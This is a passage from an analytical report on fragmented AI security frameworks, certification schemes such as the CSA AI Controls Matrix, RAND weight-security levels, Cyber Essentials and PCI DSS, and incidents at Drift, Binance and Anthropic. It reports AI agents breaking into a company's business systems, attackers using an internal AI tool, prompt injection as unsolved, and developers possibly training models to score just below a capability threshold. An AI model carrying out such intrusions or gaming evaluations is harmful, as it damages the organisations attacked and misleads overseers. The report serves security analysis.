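A common baseline would be a set of minimum controls that the main bodies all endorse. It wouldn't have to replace every specialised document. Supporters can cite *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026), which draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and warns of "decision paralysis" among organisations that face competing ones. The paper's subject is broader than security, but security teams report something similar. Rob T. Lee of SANS says students who ask which AI security framework to follow get different answers from sources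 they respect. SANS also makes the separate, stronger claim that fragmentation leads to real incidents.

The clearest benefit would be lower cost. A deployer could read one document, and a supplier could answer one set of security questions instead of a different questionnaire from every customer. Small companies would gain most because they are least able to pay someone to compare frameworks.

However, reading the documents is only part of the work. CSET has already reduced 52 documents to one, and small firms would still struggle to implement all of it. Precise crosswalks could also remove some duplicated assessments without requiring agreement on a single text. A baseline would save a lot of money only if it were short, and the bodies that wrote it would each have to leave out some controls they favour.

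A baseline could also make duties clearer. If a bank's contract with its supplier named one set of controls, neither side could later say it had been following a different framework. A regulator would have an obvious standard to compare both companies against.

That depends on how clearly the baseline assigns tasks. If it only requires "the organisation" to protect a chatbot, the bank and its supplier will have the same argument as before. To close a responsibility gap, it has to specify who restricts the chatbot's access and who checks the documents it retrieves. CoSAI's responsibility framework, written by one coalition, still left some of these tasks shared without defining each side's part. Several organisations might find it even harder to agree on such details, particularly if their members would have to pay for the controls.

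### The case for several frameworks

The Computing Community Consortium describes an earlier CSET matrix that organised about 40 process frameworks by whether they were meant for the teams that develop and run AI systems or the people who govern them. These groups need different guidance, such as advice on OAuth tokens for an engineer securing an MCP server and a document on AI strategy for a company's board.

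Having many standards can also work well. Schiff cites a study that found more than 250 technical standards involved in a single laptop. Its buyer doesn't need to know any of them, because the manufacturers have made the parts work together. But a mismatch between laptop parts usually shows up in the factory, while a company may not notice a gap between two security documents until somebody attacks it. Different readers don't necessarily need different frameworks, since CSET's guide and CoSAI's Risk Map both let people look up the material for their own role.

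Speed is a stronger reason to keep specialised frameworks. MITRE can update ATLAS every month because it doesn't need every other body to agree. MCP's maintainers discouraged dynamic client registration only six months after CoSAI had recommended it. If a common baseline had required that feature, several organisations would still have been negotiating a correction after the protocol had changed.

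Schiff suggests "living standards", which their publishers revise as the technology changes, and groups that can respond quickly to new problems. This would help, though a company can't easily write a contract around a text that may change next month. It would be better to put slow-changing rules in the baseline, such as keeping an inventory and limiting permissions, and leave specific protocols and attacks to documents that one body can revise quickly.

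The last argument for having several frameworks is that they don't all have the same gaps. For example, other lists covered server-side request forgery, which CoSAI omitted.

This protection is weaker than it looks because many frameworks share authors and text. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* reports that the project contributed 70 pages to a draft European standard for the AI Act and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. Van der Veer founded the AI Exchange, co-founded OpenCRE, co-edits the European standard and led the meeting that created MOSAIC. His involvement should make these projects more consistent, but an omission in the AI Exchange could spread to all of them. Frameworks can also have the same gap without copying each other, and Zhou and colleagues found one in the protection of customers who rent a model.

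Van der Veer's roles also matter for the choice of a baseline, because he convened MOSAIC and leads the AI Exchange, a candidate that describes itself as effectively "the standard in AI security". Schiff explains more generally that frameworks keep multiplying because governments want to be seen as leaders, companies hope to avoid stricter rules, and whoever writes the accepted standard gains influence. Those incentives would remain after the main bodies agreed on a baseline, so some organisations would probably keep publishing alternatives.

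### Starting with a short list

Schiff recommends "satisficing", or choosing a framework that is good enough and adding others as the organisation's needs and resources grow. A small bank with a customer chatbot might begin with CSET's three priorities and OWASP's LLM list. If it later gave the chatbot tools, it could add the MCP guidance. A bank with its own monitoring team could also use ATLAS.

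This would provide much of the benefit of a common baseline without a merger, as long as the starting lists from different bodies contained roughly the same controls. MOSAIC is well placed to ensure that. Its members could agree on ten or so first steps for a company that rents a model, say who should carry out each one, and link each step to the stricter versions in their own frameworks. A small deployer would probably gain more from that than from a common definition of "risk".

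## Certification and the record of older security schemes

A short list of first steps could help a small bank secure its chatbot, but customers would have to take the bank's word that it had followed the list. Certification is meant to give them evidence instead. Someone turns the guidance into requirements, the bank shows how it meets them, and an outside assessor checks the proof. The certificate can still mislead if the requirements omit an important attack, the assessor examines the wrong part of the system, or the system changes after the assessment.

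### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a control catalogue for AI systems that run in the cloud. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives, four more than the first version, in 18 domains (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). It builds on the alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so many of the domains are familiar, such as identity and access management. The Model Security domain, which covers the models themselves, contains 13 controls, about 5 percent of the total. Other domains also have AI-specific controls, but a company that already runs its cloud systems well probably meets much of the matrix before doing any work on its models.

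The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* describes five ways of analysing each control, including whether it is specific to AI or also applies to ordinary cloud services. The matrix also assigns owners to controls, much as CoSAI's responsibility framework divides duties, and covers a system's life from preparation to retirement.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) considers the assessment and audit materials that come with version 1.1 more important than the extra controls. These materials connect the matrix to STAR for AI, a programme that the alliance launched in October 2025. At launch it had two levels:

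- At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire based on the matrix, and the alliance publishes the answers in a public registry.
- At the second, the company also needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside auditor, and its answers must pass an automated check.

The control on independent assessments, which Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists as A&A-02, shows how a requirement becomes evidence. The requirement below is the one in the older cloud matrix, and the evidence is an example of what an auditor could reasonably ask for:

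| Stage | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Independent assessments against relevant standards at least once a year |
| Question | Does the company arrange such assessments? |
| Self-assessment | A yes or no, with a short explanation |
| Evidence | The latest report, its date and scope, and the assessor's links to the company |
| Outside check | An auditor reads the report and follows up on the problems it found |

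A company with a customer chatbot could truthfully tell a buyer that it had undergone a security assessment because an auditor had examined its cloud servers in January. If it connected the chatbot to its customer database in March, the statement would still be true, but nobody would have assessed the most dangerous part of the system. Buyers therefore need to know the assessment's scope and date.

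The ISO/IEC 42001 audit at the second level covers how the company manages AI, not each of the 247 controls, so the chatbot's permissions could still be too broad.

Self-assessment still has some value. Small suppliers can afford it, and a false answer is riskier in a public registry than in a private email because any customer can find it. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) argues that a listing also saves suppliers from answering the same questionnaire for every buyer, which would reduce some of the duplicated work that fragmentation causes. The number of companies in the registry measures only adoption, and it would not measure that very well if it combined the two levels.

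### RAND's security levels

The AI Controls Matrix starts from controls. The research organisation RAND took the opposite approach to protecting model weights and started from the attacker. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should probably stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
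|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

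RAND also suggests measures for each level, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting how many employees can access them and, at the highest level, isolating the network completely. RAND did not think developers could reach level 5 at the time, and expected them to need help from national security agencies.

The levels let a company state a more specific goal than "we protect our weights." At level 3, for example, a criminal group with a million dollars should usually fail to steal them. But such a claim is expensive to test. A company could hire a red team to imitate a level 2 attacker for a few weeks. Imitating a level 5 attacker would take the resources of a large intelligence agency, so an outsider would have to judge the design instead of trying to break in. Experts also regard compliance with AI security standards in general as hard to verify.

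Some developers have used RAND's scale or something close to it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended protection in line with level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations did not describe the company's existing security.

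Anthropic gave more detail when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It announced a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls, including limits on how much data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because weights are very large files, these limits slow down copying and make a thief easier to catch. The standard was aimed at criminal groups and most other attackers outside governments. However, a revision that month excluded sophisticated insiders. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so treating Anthropic's standard as equivalent to level 3 would overestimate it.

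Both companies were describing their own plans and work, so neither statement replaces an outside assessment. A bank that rents a model also learns little from them about its own risks, because an attacker can trick the bank's chatbot into revealing customer records without stealing the model's weights.

### The White House's unpublished framework

RAND's security levels and the AI Controls Matrix are public. The White House finished a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models by 1 August 2026 but has refused to publish it.

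The framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, printed in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, developers should be able to:

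1. Ask the government whether a model in development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

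Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad release in July. The think tank argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse the request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

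This is good evidence of pressure, though most of it predates the finished framework. It doesn't show that the government was wrong about the models, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate. The think tank opposes much of what the administration does. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) makes a similar case, but Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent support.

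The secrecy led to a separate dispute. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to release the text, and that the text says it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. After the administration showed the framework to selected companies in August, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its publication in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Small developers can't prepare for a review if only their larger competitors have seen the rules, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely excluded smaller and open-source developers.

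Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on. Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

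On 30 October, the government nevertheless withheld everything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of 30 records, 60 pages in all:

| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
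| Draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The earliest of the 28 messages dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and one day before OpenAI's limited launch. The government was apparently approving partners before it had finished writing the rules. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government could withhold the records.

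Some secrecy is reasonable. A published test of hacking ability could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of early users could help attackers choose targets. The reason for keeping all seven pages of the framework secret, including any rules on deadlines, confidentiality and appeals, is less clear. The government could publish those rules and keep the test classified. Without those rules, outsiders can't tell whether a company followed the framework or whether the government treated two companies alike.

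The White House has published a second, more general agreement. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. It uses Trump's new name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. That order accounts for NIST's otherwise puzzling change of terms. The accord has four layers:

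- The company sets controls on what its models can do, including controls to stop them from getting into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The third layer goes further than a first-level STAR listing because it requires an outside auditor. But an auditor needs standards to audit against, and the companies have so far agreed only to meet regularly to establish them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. If the companies chose their own auditors, wrote their own standards and kept the results private, the public would learn little from the audits.

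### An audit of the standards themselves

An auditor can find a company fully compliant and still miss a serious weakness if the standard leaves it out. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) tried to measure how often that might happen by examining three documents: the NIST AI RMF, the AI and data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, a checklist for trustworthy AI that an expert group wrote for the European Commission.

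They identified 136 security concerns in the three documents and scored them with four measures. These covered how severe the risks were, how open they left a system to attack, what share the document failed to address, and what caused the gaps. The main results were:

- The AI RMF did not address 69.23 percent of the risks they identified.
- The ICO toolkit left 80 percent of the high-risk concerns unresolved.
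- ALTAI had the highest score for exposure to attack, at 0.51.
- Vague processes were the main cause of gaps in ALTAI, while weak instructions for putting advice into practice were the main cause in the other two.

The last finding is the most useful because it agrees with CoSAI's and CSET's complaints that guidance sets goals without explaining how to reach them. The percentages are less informative because they measure the documents against concerns that the researchers chose and rated themselves, and another team could choose different ones. The percentages also look more precise than they are. A result of 69.23 percent could come from 9 concerns out of 13, or 36 out of 52, so reclassifying one or two concerns could change it noticeably.

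None of the three documents is mainly a catalogue of security controls, so a company using the AI RMF alongside the AI Controls Matrix might have few of the gaps the study counts. The study also has no data on breaches, so it can't show that organisations using the lowest-scoring document suffered more attacks.

### Cyber Essentials

For evidence about breaches and losses, it is better to look at ordinary security, where certification has a longer record. The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations from common attacks over the internet. It requires only five kinds of control:

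- firewalls
- secure settings
- prompt security updates
- control over who has access
- protection against malicious software

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's computers, for example by checking a sample of laptops for the updates the organisation says it installs.

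In *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), Such and colleagues at Lancaster University tested the five controls against 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit remotely with widely available tools. They worked out what would happen on the networks of small and medium-sized firms with and without the controls, and found that the controls fully or partly countered nearly all of the vulnerabilities.

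The study compares the same networks with and without the controls, so its results aren't skewed by ways certified firms may differ from others. But it assumes that firms set up and maintain the controls properly, and it leaves out attacks that use other methods, such as an employee stealing data. The study is therefore strong evidence that the advice is good, but weaker evidence that certification makes firms follow it.

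In the government's 2024 impact evaluation, 82 percent of organisations currently using the scheme said they were confident that its controls protected them against common threats. This is evidence of satisfaction more than of security, because people who have paid for a certificate have a reason to think well of it and may not notice the attacks that succeed.

The government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims than those without it. Claims are a much better measure than opinions, because a claim usually means that somebody lost money. If the certificate caused the whole difference, it would be one of the most effective measures in security.

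It probably didn't cause all of it. Careful firms are more likely to get certified, and they would have made fewer claims anyway. The observed difference in claims has two parts:

observed difference = effect of certification + difference that would have existed without it

An invented example shows how large the second part can be. Suppose that 1 percent of careful firms and 10 percent of careless firms make a claim each year, and that certification has no effect at all:

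| Group | Careful firms | Careless firms | Firms making a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 90% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Not certified | 20% | 80% | 8.2% |

The certified group makes 77 percent fewer claims, even though the certificate did nothing. With these claim rates, selection alone could produce a difference of at most 90 percent, so a figure of 92 percent suggests that the controls probably help. But the real gap between careful and careless firms could be larger than in the example, and certified firms may also differ in size, industry or insurance terms.

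The problem is worse when few organisations take part, because those that do are more likely to be unusual. In the government's 2024 survey of cyber breaches, only about 3 percent of businesses said they followed Cyber Essentials. Some firms certify because a government contract requires it, which could make them less unusual. A study comparing those firms before and after the requirement would be more convincing than a simple comparison of policyholders.

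Selection can also make a certificate look worse than it is, or attract the wrong firms. In *Adverse Selection in Online Trust Certifications*, Edelman (2011) found that websites with the well-known TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The seal was fairly easy to get, and dishonest sites had more to gain from looking honest. A stricter seal did not have this problem. An AI certificate based only on a company's own answers could attract weak suppliers in the same way.

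### The payment-card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the main card companies created in 2004, differs from voluntary schemes because businesses that handle card data have to follow it under their contracts. Its twelve requirements include protecting stored card data, restricting access and testing security regularly. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, usually by an approved outside assessor, while many smaller ones fill in a questionnaire. Businesses that don't comply can face fines or lose the ability to take cards.

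Making a standard compulsory removes some of the selection problem, since careless firms have to take part too, but it doesn't ensure that firms stay compliant. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that the share of organisations it examined that were fully compliant at an interim check fell from 55.4 percent in 2016 to 27.9 percent in 2019. Most of these organisations had passed a full assessment before, so a certificate was a poor guide to their security a few months later.

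Verizon also reported that, over several years of investigating card breaches, it had not found a single company that was fully compliant when the breach happened. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, though supporters often cite it as proof that the standard works. Investigators look for the weakness that let the attacker in, and the standard is so broad that this weakness will nearly always violate some requirement. An assessor visiting the same company a month earlier might have passed it.

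Some of the best-known breaches hit companies that had been certified as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard. An assessor had certified the payment processor Heartland in 2008, the year attackers were stealing data from about 130 million cards. The retailer Target received its certification in September 2013, two months before attackers began stealing about 40 million card numbers. These cases show that a company can hold a valid certificate and still have a serious weakness. They don't show that the standard is useless, since nobody knows how many breaches it prevented.

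The best study of the certification process is *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019), which tested PCI scanning services on an online shop with 35 vulnerabilities that the researchers could switch on and off. None of the six scanners fully followed the standard's own scanning guidelines, and some certified the shop while it still had major vulnerabilities.

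The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping websites and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have prevented certification. A site can break a rule without being easy to rob, so this figure doesn't measure how many sites attackers had broken into. The test with the artificial shop is more persuasive because the researchers knew which flaws it had and could see which ones the scanners missed.

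### What carries over to AI

The Cyber Essentials results are most relevant to the ordinary parts of an AI system. Many of the weaknesses that scans have found in MCP servers, such as missing logins, have simple, well-known remedies. Requiring a short list of controls and checking them would probably help with these, as it does with office computers. There is less reason to expect much from a catalogue of 247 controls, because the Lancaster study tested only five basic kinds of control and companies struggle to keep even the twelve PCI DSS requirements in place.

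Prompt injection is different because no known control reliably stops it. A Cyber Essentials assessor can check that a laptop has the latest update, which will fix the flaw, but a chatbot that resists a thousand hostile prompts in testing may still fail on the next one. It makes more sense to certify limits on the damage an attack can do. Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" in agents that can read private data, read text from strangers and send information out. An assessor can check an agent's permissions for all three without having to predict every possible prompt.

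AI systems also change faster than most payment systems. A developer may update a rented model without the deployer changing anything, and adding a tool can take an afternoon and give an agent access to another database. Companies fell out of compliance with PCI DSS between yearly assessments even without such changes. An AI certificate would therefore need to list the model version and tools it covers and specify which changes require a new assessment.

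Researchers could copy the artificial shop by building a chatbot with known faults, such as excessive permissions and a tool that runs any command, and submitting it to several AI auditors. This would be cheaper than waiting for breaches and would show whether the auditors examine the running system or mainly its documents.

Insurance data will be harder to copy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Three people used public materials to code whether the insurer in each combination appeared to cover the threat, exclude it or leave it unclear. They counted a threat as covered if the insurer's advertising named it. The figures are therefore an upper limit on the cover that insurers openly offer, and they do not include data on actual claims.

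The study still shows several obstacles to repeating the Cyber Essentials comparison. An insurer might record the same prompt injection as a cyberattack, a technology error or a crime, depending on the policy. If AI claims are scattered across these categories, they are hard to count. Some insurers now exclude AI losses altogether. An excluded loss may produce no claim, so a firm with an AI exclusion could appear safer than one with good cover.

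If thousands of companies rent the same AI model and it fails, they may all make insurance claims in the same week, whether or not they are certified. Leung and colleagues consider this the clearest new problem for insurers, who normally rely on their customers' losses being largely independent. Such a failure would also distort a comparison of certified and uncertified firms, because one bad update could outweigh years of ordinary claims. A study would have to record which model each firm used and compare firms that used the same one.

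An insurer or government could deal with the selection problem by offering free certification to a random half of a group of small deployers. It would then compare losses between the two halves, counting firms that declined the offer in the half that received it. Careful firms would still accept more often, but both halves would contain about the same number of them. If serious losses were too rare to compare, the insurer or government could send harmless test attacks to both halves and count how many succeeded.

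## Whether fragmentation explains real security failures

The most direct public claim that fragmented guidance leads to breaches comes from the SANS Institute, in its April 2026 announcement of MOSAIC. When a practitioner opens ten documents and finds ten definitions of "AI risk", it argues, the cost of fragmentation "shows up as real incidents". Just before this, SANS gives two figures from its 2026 workforce research:

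- 60 percent of organisations say their teams lack the skills to defend against current threats.
- 27 percent report breaches directly linked to those gaps.

Neither figure measures conflicting guidance. A company may lack skilled staff because it can't afford them or because few people have the right training. The first figure concerns current threats in general, not just threats to AI systems. The second depends on organisations' own opinions of what caused their breaches, and the announcement doesn't say how many organisations answered. SANS sells security training, so it benefits when employers worry about skills.

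Fragmentation could still cause part of the skills problem. People probably take longer to learn a subject when their sources use different terms, and Rob T. Lee of SANS says defenders have complained for two years that conflicting guidance slows them down. But delays don't necessarily lead to breaches. To show that fragmentation causes security failures, SANS would need a case in which the delay or confusion led somebody to leave out a control, and its announcement doesn't include one.

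### Three incidents

Three recent incidents involved an AI product or an AI company, and enough is public about them to test the claim at least partly.

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, used OAuth tokens to connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Salesloft said that an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. Google's threat researchers reported that the thieves used the tokens for about ten days in August to copy data from Salesforce, and that more than 700 organisations might be affected. Salesloft did not explain in its September 2025 statement how the intruder got into the GitHub account. The chatbot's language model had no known part in the theft.

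The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 was far more costly, at $6.3 billion. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's own report:

1. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool that he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his work and his colleagues.
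2. In September, they offered another engineer a fake job. After several interviews, they had him download a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

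Press accounts don't explain what the AI tool was for or how the attackers used it. The attackers may have injected instructions into it or asked it to do things the engineer was allowed to do.

The third incident caused much less damage. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which invites outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

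*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the weaknesses as flaws in business software that Anthropic used. It is unclear which product was at fault or exactly what was wrong with it.

### What was missing in each case

Fragmentation is a plausible cause if frameworks disagreed about the missing control, or if only some of them mentioned it. The table gives the most likely answers from what is public:

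| Question | Drift | Binance | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did guidance already name the control? | Yes: limit where a token works | Yes: keep unknown code off work computers and limit permissions | Probably: fix known flaws and limit what outside software can reach |
| Did frameworks disagree about it? | No sign of it | Possibly, on how far to limit an AI tool | Unknown |
| Was it in place? | At some customers | Only partly | Unknown, though monitoring worked in part |
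| Was responsibility unclear? | Possibly | No sign of it | Unknown |

The clearest comparison is among Drift's customers. The identity company Okta also used Drift, and the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. They failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. OAuth's official security advice, updated in January 2025, recommends another defence, tying each token to the software that received it so that a thief can't use it elsewhere.

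The companies that lost data included Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which both sell security products and are Premier Sponsors of CoSAI. They very likely knew that tokens can be restricted, and it is unlikely that conflicting definitions of AI risk stopped them from doing so.

A responsibility gap is a better explanation. Salesloft had to keep the tokens safe, but each customer could limit what a stolen token could access. A customer could easily have assumed token security was Salesloft's job and never checked its own settings. CoSAI's AI Shared Responsibility Framework addresses this kind of misunderstanding, but CoSAI published it nine months after the theft. There is no public evidence of how many customers misunderstood their role, and some may have known about the settings but not used them because they were inconvenient.

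At Binance, most of the failures had nothing to do with AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, lists five factors besides the AI tool: a tampered package manager (a program that installs other software), a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. Cybore sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a reason to emphasise fake interviews, but his list largely fits Binance's own account.

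Segal's main advice is to run unknown code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He also points out that an engineer who becomes suspicious after a fake interview may keep quiet, because reporting it would reveal his job search. Segal doesn't know whether this happened at Binance, but he suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward. Such a promise would cost almost nothing, and merging AI frameworks would not produce it.

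The company's response was also fairly conventional. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that the company rebuilt systems and retired credentials connected with the affected engineers. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, also reports new security measures.

In the three cases, differing advice might have mattered only for Binance's internal AI tool. If the tool followed the loosest of the OWASP AI Exchange's versions of least privilege, in which an assistant has all its user's rights, anyone who controlled the engineer's computer could use the tool to do whatever the engineer was allowed to do. A stricter version might have stopped or slowed the attackers.

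Even so, fragmentation would be to blame only if Binance had chosen the loose version because a framework recommended it, or because the frameworks left the company unsure what to do. No public evidence suggests either. A company might also choose broad permissions because they make a tool more useful.

The Anthropic case gives the least information about fragmentation. The agents were the attackers and they broke into business software, so guidance on protecting AI systems may not have been relevant. Anthropic was a founding member of CoSAI and should know the main frameworks well. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a short news summary, Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access that day. If so, at least one standard control worked, though not before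 the agents had reached some data.

None of the three cases supports SANS's claim, and Drift counts against it. They resemble EchoLeak, in which Microsoft already had defences that failed, and the MCP servers that lacked a login despite years of general advice to require one. Still, this is weak evidence that fragmentation never causes breaches. Companies write incident reports to explain how an attacker got in. They rarely say which documents the security team had read or why it left out a control, so if conflicting advice had confused somebody at Salesloft, the public would probably never find out.

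Large, well-known incidents are also a poor sample for judging whether fragmentation causes harm. Binance and Anthropic can afford specialists to compare frameworks. If fragmentation does harm anyone, it is more likely to be a small firm where one person handles security alongside other duties, and breaches at such firms seldom make the news.

### Other explanations

Surveys and interviews point more often to missing access controls, haste, lack of knowledge and cost.

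For IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach* report, the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Thirteen percent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those said they lacked proper access controls for AI. Nearly every security framework recommends access controls, so this looks like a failure to follow existing guidance.

The 97 percent figure is based on only 78 organisations (13 percent of 600) and has no comparison group. If 95 percent of organisations without an AI breach also lacked these controls, their absence would explain very little about the breaches. IBM also sells security products and services. Its report is better evidence that many companies haven't limited access to their AI systems than that this caused their breaches.

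Security managers often complain about haste. The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026) promotes a guide from Sygnia, a company that helps organisations respond to attacks, and cites Sygnia's survey of 600 senior IT and security leaders. Of those surveyed, 63 percent expected AI to be fully embedded in their organisation by 2027, while 73 percent of the security decision-makers said they would not be fully ready for a significant attack tomorrow. The second figure probably exaggerates the problem, because few careful managers would call themselves fully ready.

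The article blames pressure to move quickly, which makes security reviews and supplier checks secondary. It also warns about agents with excessive permissions. It gives no survey figures for either, so these are the company's opinions, although they fit what happened with many MCP servers. Its remark that leaders usually see the need for oversight but have no "proven playbook" gives the fragmentation argument some support, because a company with dozens of frameworks to choose from can still lack one that it knows will work.

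Many people who build AI systems know little about attacks on them, according to research reviewed in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025). In one interview study, almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24 percent had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, such as data poisoning. Another study, of 28 organisations, found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems.

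Researchers published those two studies in 2020 and 2021, before NIST released the AI RMF and OWASP its first list for language models, so conflicts between those frameworks can't explain why people knew so little then. Awareness has probably improved since, but the timing suggests that the problem has deeper causes, such as university courses that leave out security and employers that care more about whether a model works than whether it is secure.

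A third interview study, of small companies, comes closer to supporting SANS's argument. Practitioners often could not clearly distinguish attacks specific to machine learning from ordinary security threats. Inconsistent terms could cause this confusion, but so could a lack of training.

The newest study of practitioners, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 12 professionals, too few to settle much. The researchers recruited them through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and their university's alumni message board, and paid each of them $5. Respondents with education or work experience in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, but experience with machine learning itself made no clear difference.

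Kakkad and colleagues ran six such comparisons, and three had p-values below the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. A common correction for running six tests lowers the threshold to about 0.8 percent, and only the privacy result would pass it. The two security results had p-values of 1.7 and 3.5 percent. The study also measured concern, which doesn't necessarily lead people to protect a system. The results are at most a hint that security training matters more than experience with AI.

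Cost and effort may explain more security failures than fragmentation does. Appel describes security as an economic choice, in which defences cost money and can make a model less accurate. Appel says the MITRE and NIST frameworks offer practical help, but that using them takes more training than many teams have.

Model cards are a useful test of whether fragmentation is to blame, because the format is fairly simple and well known. A 2022 study found that fewer than half of the models it examined had one, even though developers were encouraged to write them. Fewer than 20 percent of the cards had the sections on risks and limitations filled in. Appel cites the effort involved as an important reason.

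Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards and similar documents, which currently leave security out. This would close that gap in coverage, but it would also make the documents longer, and developers already leave the most relevant sections blank. Tools that help developers fill in the answers, which Appel also discusses, would probably do more than the new section alone.

None of this research seems to have included a direct question about whether conflicting guidance had made people omit a control. The surveys therefore show that other causes are common, but don't rule out fragmentation as a common cause too.

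### What experts would do first

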